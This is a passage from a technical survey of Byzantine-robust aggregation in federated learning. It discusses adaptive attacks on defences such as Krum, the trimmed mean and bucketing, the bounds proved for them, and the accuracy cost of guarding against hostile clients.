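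Here the tests give attackers more knowledge than the threat model does. The threat model doesn't specify whether attackers see honest updates, but several of the attacks use statistics of those updates. For the defence-aware attack, the attacker must also know the aggregation rule and have a good idea of what honest clients will send. This attack keeps the direction of the *Fall of Empires* attack, runs many possible strengths through the complete defence and uses the one that would move the final result most.

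On CIFAR10 and Purchase, this attack did little more harm than the ordinary version. On Fashion-MNIST it reduced accuracy more noticeably, and the hostile clients' share of the weight sometimes jumped, though it stayed below 36%, the proportion of clients that were hostile. Shome and Eiers rightly call the test restricted. An update with a million parameters can change in a million independent directions, and the attacker searched along only one. Many different updates can also produce the same five numbers, and the attacker did not search among them for harmful ones.

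Their theory has a similar limit. Under it, a fixed attack's footprint separates from the honest clients' footprint, with high probability, if the distance between their centres is greater than the sum of the two radii. If the radii are 2 and 3, footprints with centres 7 apart separate, but those with centres 4 apart may overlap. The theory doesn't bound the harm the second attack can do. Shome and Eiers argue that attacks with small footprints are also less likely to do much harm, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

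### Researchers who attack their own defence

Yue and colleagues first compared existing defences on three tasks, with 30 clients holding dissimilar data, and found that none was best against every attack. They argue that many defences that supposedly need no knowledge of the attack implicitly rely on restricted threat models. One of these, centred clipping, limits how far each update can be from a running average of past updates. It failed completely on all three tasks against an attack designed around that average.

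They also found that testing attacks one at a time can miss a weakness. A defence called FreqFed, which groups similar updates and keeps the largest group, resisted a backdoor attack and the *Fall of Empires* attack when each was run alone. It did much worse when half the hostile clients ran one attack and half ran the other. The mixture is another strategy in S, as used in the bounds above, and the two separate results did not show how well FreqFed would resist it.

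Yue and colleagues' own defence runs several rules in every round. In one version, the server keeps whichever result gives the lowest loss on 100 reference examples. It avoided severe failures against the existing attacks, and many papers would have ended their tests there. Yue and colleagues then designed TrapSetter, an attack that looks for a model close to the expected one that performs badly on the attacker's data. When 30% to 50% of clients were hostile, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than the other attacks did. The first tests had underestimated the possible harm by at least that much.

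Even TrapSetter leaves much of an omniscient attacker's knowledge unused. It predicts the next model as if the server used a plain mean, and each hostile client picks its attack strength at random from a range. An attacker who knew the set of rules and the 100 reference examples could work out which rule the server would choose and adapt to it. The 5 to 15 points are therefore another lower bound.

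### What a faithful test reports

A faithful test lists separately what the threat model lets the attacker know and what each attack uses. Both lists cover the global model, the learning rate, the number of updates, the aggregation rule and its settings, the honest updates, and any random choices or reference data on the server. The second list would show that label-flipping uses none of these items directly, or that an attack described as adaptive was designed for a different rule.

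At least one attack should target what is new in the defence. For Fang and colleagues (2025), that would be the choice of which update to copy, and for Ergisi and colleagues, the penalty for similarity. Tuning an old attack's strength is an easy start, but it explores only one direction. It also helps to report how many attacks and settings the researchers tried, since a failed search over five strengths is much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed search over thousands of different updates.

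If a paper reported results at several levels of attacker knowledge, readers who disagree about what real attackers know could all use it. It could run the same attack once with the honest updates and once with estimates of them from the hostile clients' own data, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr do. For each level, it should report the worst result from any attack that the level permits. For Ergisi and colleagues' rule in the table above, that result would be 68.4% at every level, because even the least informed attacker can flip signs.

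If the defence has a proof, the researchers can check its conditions on the model they train. In a simulation they know which clients are honest, so they can estimate both sides of cσ < ‖g‖ every few rounds. They have to allow for noise in the estimate. If σ is the typical distance of an honest gradient from g, the average of h independent honest gradients has an expected squared length of

‖g‖² + σ²/h

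With 14 honest clients and σ = 1, noise adds 1/14, or about 0.071, to the squared length of the measured average. If the measured length is 0.3, its square is 0.09, which leaves about 0.019 for ‖g‖². The true gradient's length is then about 0.14, less than half the measured value, and the condition fails for any c above 0.14. The paper can report the round in which the condition first fails and start its strongest attacks there, since the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

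## What a worst-case guarantee requires and costs

Planning for the strongest attacker can lower accuracy even if no attacker appears. Without an attack, García-Márquez and colleagues' models reached 0.97 accuracy on CIFAR10 with the plain mean and 0.84 with Krum. A better aggregation rule can avoid some of this loss, but the rest comes from having to tolerate f hostile clients, whatever they know.

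### Krum's conditions

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum is resilient, in the sense defined earlier, under two conditions. One is that n > 2f + 2. The other is the limit on noise from the previous section, written out in full:

c · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here σ is the standard deviation of an honest gradient in each of the d parameters, so √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient g. The noise factor c depends on n and f:

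c = √(2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)))

With 20 clients and f = 4, the condition on numbers holds easily, since 20 > 10. The noise factor is

c = √(2(16 + (56 + 240)/10)) = √91.2 ≈ 9.55

For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000, so σ must be below about 1/9,550 of the true gradient's length. This means an honest gradient can typically differ from the true one by only about a tenth of the true gradient's length. At f = 8, the largest value that n > 2f + 2 allows with 20 clients, the factor rises from about 9.55 to 28.4.

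Clients can reduce the noise by using larger batches, since averaging over B training examples divides σ by √B. If the gradient from a single example typically differs from g by ten times the length of g, each client needs more than 91.2 × 10² = 9,120 examples per round. If the noise stays the same, this minimum rises to 36,480 when training has halved the length of the gradient, and to 912,000 when the gradient is a tenth of its original length. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing only that the model reaches an almost flat region, where ‖g‖ is at most c√d · σ.

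The factor of 9.55 is partly a product of the 2017 proof. Bareilles and colleagues instead bound the distance between a rule's output and the honest clients' mean, written Δ̄. They look for the smallest κ such that, for any updates at all,

‖A(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) − Δ̄‖² ≤ κ × (the honest updates' average squared distance from Δ̄)

For their version of Krum, which uses one more neighbour, they prove that κ is at most (1 + √2)²(n − f)/(n − 2f), or about 7.8 in the example. Since Δ̄ equals g on average, Krum's average output points in roughly the right direction whenever √7.8 ≈ 2.8 times the typical noise is less than ‖g‖. The typical noise in honest gradients can therefore be up to about 36% of ‖g‖, instead of 10%. For MultiKrum with m = 16, κ is at most 4.4 and the limit is about 47%. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 here.

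Clients can also send a running average of their gradients over successive rounds, called momentum. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, analyse this method when the server takes a trimmed mean. They prove that, for losses on which every flat point is a minimum, the error due to noise shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, even if hostile clients can send anything. So a server that uses a suitable rule can reduce this error towards zero by training for longer.

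### Setting f too low or too high

An operator has to choose f without knowing how many clients are hostile. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the choice is wrong. Let q be the actual number of hostile clients.

If f is less than q, the operator may have no protection. The error of a rule such as the trimmed mean then has no upper limit, and Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that the loss grows forever in some training problems.

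If f is at least q, the guarantee holds but becomes weaker as f rises. Let ζ² be a bound on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, so that a larger ζ means more dissimilar data. Let μ measure how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. In some problems, the model's loss stays above the minimum by at least

fζ² / (2μ(n − q − f))

With 20 clients and no attackers, the fraction f/(n − q − f) is 0.05 for f = 1, 0.25 for f = 4 and 0.67 for f = 8.

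This loss can occur without any attacker. Suppose all 20 clients are honest and the model has one parameter, whose best value is 0 for 16 clients and −1 for the other four. The best compromise is −0.2. A rule with f = 4 must still settle on 0 and ignore the four clients at −1, even though they are honest, because it has to guard against the possibility that all four are lying, and the other 16 agree exactly.

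Chen, Zhang and Huang also trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 16 clients. The server used a trimmed mean with k = f, and hostile clients sent random noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | None hostile, very different data | None hostile, similar data | Four hostile, very different data | Four hostile, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 (plain mean) | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
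| f = 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| f = 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| f = 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Setting f one too low was almost as bad as having no defence. Setting it too high reduced performance only slightly when clients had similar data, but by up to 22 points when their data were very different.

When clients had very different data and f = 4, the model did better with four hostile clients than with none. The server drops eight of the 16 values for each parameter, and without an attack all eight are honest. With the attack, some of the dropped values were probably random noise, so the server discarded fewer honest ones.

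### When honest clients disagree

Other rules also lose accuracy when honest clients' data differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained models on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and made each successive digit rarer than the last. When clients held different data, accuracy was 98.8% with the plain mean, 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the median. They explain that models trained with the robust rules learned only the few most common digits. For example, if six clients send −1 and five send 1, the mean is −0.09, but Krum and the median both return −1.

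Attackers can make this worse by imitating an honest client. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all the hostile clients copy the same honest client's update, so the server can't tell them from the original. When 5 of 25 clients were hostile and the clients' data was dissimilar, accuracy was 92.7% under the plain mean, 64.3% under the median and 37.3% under Krum. Accuracy was 91.5% under centred clipping, but Yue and colleagues later defeated that rule with an attack designed for it.

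Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a partial remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of s and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging divides the variance between honest inputs by s, but one hostile client can corrupt its group's average. With four hostile clients among 20, grouping in pairs can corrupt four of the ten averages, which is more than Krum's condition allows.

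No aggregation rule can remove the problem entirely. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bounds may make it impossible to reach the exact optimum when clients' data differ. Farhadkhani and colleagues adapt the proof to attackers who can only tamper with their own training data. Suppose the model is a single number that should equal the average of the honest clients' data. Sixteen clients hold the value 0, four hold 10, and the server knows that up to four may be hostile.

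If the four clients holding 10 are hostile, the right answer is 0. But if four of those holding 0 are hostile, the honest clients are the other 12 and the four holding 10, so the right answer is 40/16 = 2.5. The server receives the same updates in both cases. Whatever answer it gives will be wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them, and further rounds of training provide no new information. In general, there are problems in which the model's loss exceeds the minimum by at least

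(f/(n − f)) · ζ²/(4μ)

The hostile clients in this proof follow the training procedure but use false data. They don't need to know the aggregation rule or see any honest update, so the limit still applies if an operator assumes a less informed attacker.

The limit depends on how much honest clients disagree, and it disappears if ζ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum when the differences are mild or when the model is large enough to fit all the honest clients' data. With a model that large, every honest client's gradient is zero at the same point, so the clients no longer disagree there.

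### Arbitrary updates against poisoned data

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that defending against arbitrary updates is not "an overkill", even if the real threat is only poisoned data, as critics of worst-case analysis may argue. Data poisoning alone can cause an excess loss of order (f/n) · ζ²/μ, and the trimmed mean with momentum keeps the excess loss to the same order against arbitrary updates.

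This shows that the effects of both kinds of attacker grow in the same way with f, n and ζ, but it doesn't show that they are equal. For n = 20 and f = 4, the lower bound under data poisoning is ζ²/(16μ), while the upper bound under arbitrary updates is 12ζ²/μ, which is 192 times as large. Given that gap, a rule designed only for poisoned data might do considerably better. The result also covers only untargeted attacks and losses on which every flat point is a minimum.

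The lower bound is also a worst case, because its proof uses the least favorable data. It is a reply to critics who want to limit what hostile clients can send, but not to those who expect only ordinary label-flipping.

Allowing arbitrary updates provably affects how well a model performs on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) study a rule called SMEA, which averages the set of n − f gradients whose greatest variance in any direction is smallest. They ask how much the trained model can change if one honest client replaces one training example, because a model that is very sensitive to individual examples may do well on its training data but badly on other data.

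In one example, 15 clients, five of them hostile, train a model with one parameter. Five honest gradients are 1 and the other five are −1, so their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. The server averages the ten values that are closest together. If the hostile clients all send 2, those ten are the five 1s and the five 2s, which have a variance of only 0.25 and an average of 1.5. If one honest client then changes one example and its gradient falls slightly below 1, the hostile clients notice and start sending an enormous number instead. The server rejects their values and averages the ten honest gradients, which gives nearly 0, so changing a single example has altered the direction of the whole training run.

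In this problem, attackers who can only poison data can't do the same. Every gradient computed from valid data lies between −1 and 1, so they can't send 2. They must also fix their data before training begins, so they can't react to a change in someone else's data. An attacker who can send anything could react here even without seeing the honest updates. If it knew what global model to expect, it could notice the change one round late.

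The table compares the two kinds of attacker. The sensitivity results are for SMEA with convex (bowl-shaped) losses and show the extra sensitivity that hostile clients cause.

| What they affect | Poisoned data | Arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|
| Excess training loss | Order (f/n) · ζ²/μ | Same order |
| Sensitivity to one example, f below n/3 | Order f/(n − f) | At most order √(f/(n − f)) |
| Sensitivity to one example, f at least n/3 | Order f/(n − f) | At least order √(f/(n − 2f)) |

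Boudou and colleagues also construct data on which greater sensitivity causes a proportionally greater error on new examples. When at least a third of clients are hostile, arbitrary updates can increase that error, relative to the worst data poisoning, by a factor of order

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f))

This expression is 2 when f = n/3 and about 5.2 when 49 of 100 clients are hostile. For hostile shares below one third, including the 20% common in tests, the paper doesn't prove that the errors differ in order. In its numerical example with 15 clients, arbitrary updates did more harm at every f from 1 to 7. It remains open whether the difference below one third is only a constant factor.

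The results on training loss and on new data are compatible because they measure different things. Training loss depends on how accurately the server estimates the direction of each step, and in the worst case poisoned data can distort that estimate about as much as arbitrary updates can. Sensitivity depends on how the hostile clients respond when an honest client's data change.

An operator could also restrict what hostile clients can send. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show that its update follows from data it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. An attacker could then only poison data. The server would still need a robust rule, and the limit set by differences among honest clients' data would remain.

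### An insurance premium or a loss to honest users

Yin and colleagues describe the accuracy that even an optimal rule gives up to guard against Byzantine failures as "a price that is unavoidable". On this view, the operator accepts a slightly worse model, whether or not an attack occurs, in return for avoiding a ruined one.

Chen and colleagues' (2025) results allow a rough calculation of when such a premium is worth paying. With very different data and no attack, choosing f = 4 instead of the plain mean costs 17.1 points of accuracy. If four hostile clients send noise, the same choice saves 44.6 points. It therefore pays on average if the chance of such an attack is above

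17.1/(17.1 + 44.6) ≈ 28%

With similar data, the cost is 2.3 points and the saving is 65.8, so the threshold falls to about 3.4%.

This calculation assumes that the operator would keep a model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Robust aggregation is more valuable against a loss of accuracy small enough to go unnoticed. It may also require more computation. Krum compares every pair of updates, which means 190 comparisons for 20 clients and about 12.5 million for 5,000.

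The alternative view is that a robust rule imposes a guaranteed loss on honest users to protect them from an attacker who may never come. Most of the platforms surveyed earlier list no robust rule, which is consistent with this view. The loss is also uneven. In the example with 16 clients at 0 and four at −1, the four lose almost all their influence over the model. If the clients were hospitals, those with unusual patients would probably bear most of the loss, though they might need a shared model as much as the others do.

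An operator who finds the drawbacks of a worst-case guarantee too great would gain little by assuming only that attackers can't see honest updates, because the lower bounds depend on f, n and the differences between clients. Lowering f helps much more. With 100 clients and no attackers, reducing f from 20 to 1 cuts the fraction f/(n − q − f) from 0.25 to about 0.01. But lowering f is safe only if the operator has good evidence about the number of hostile clients.
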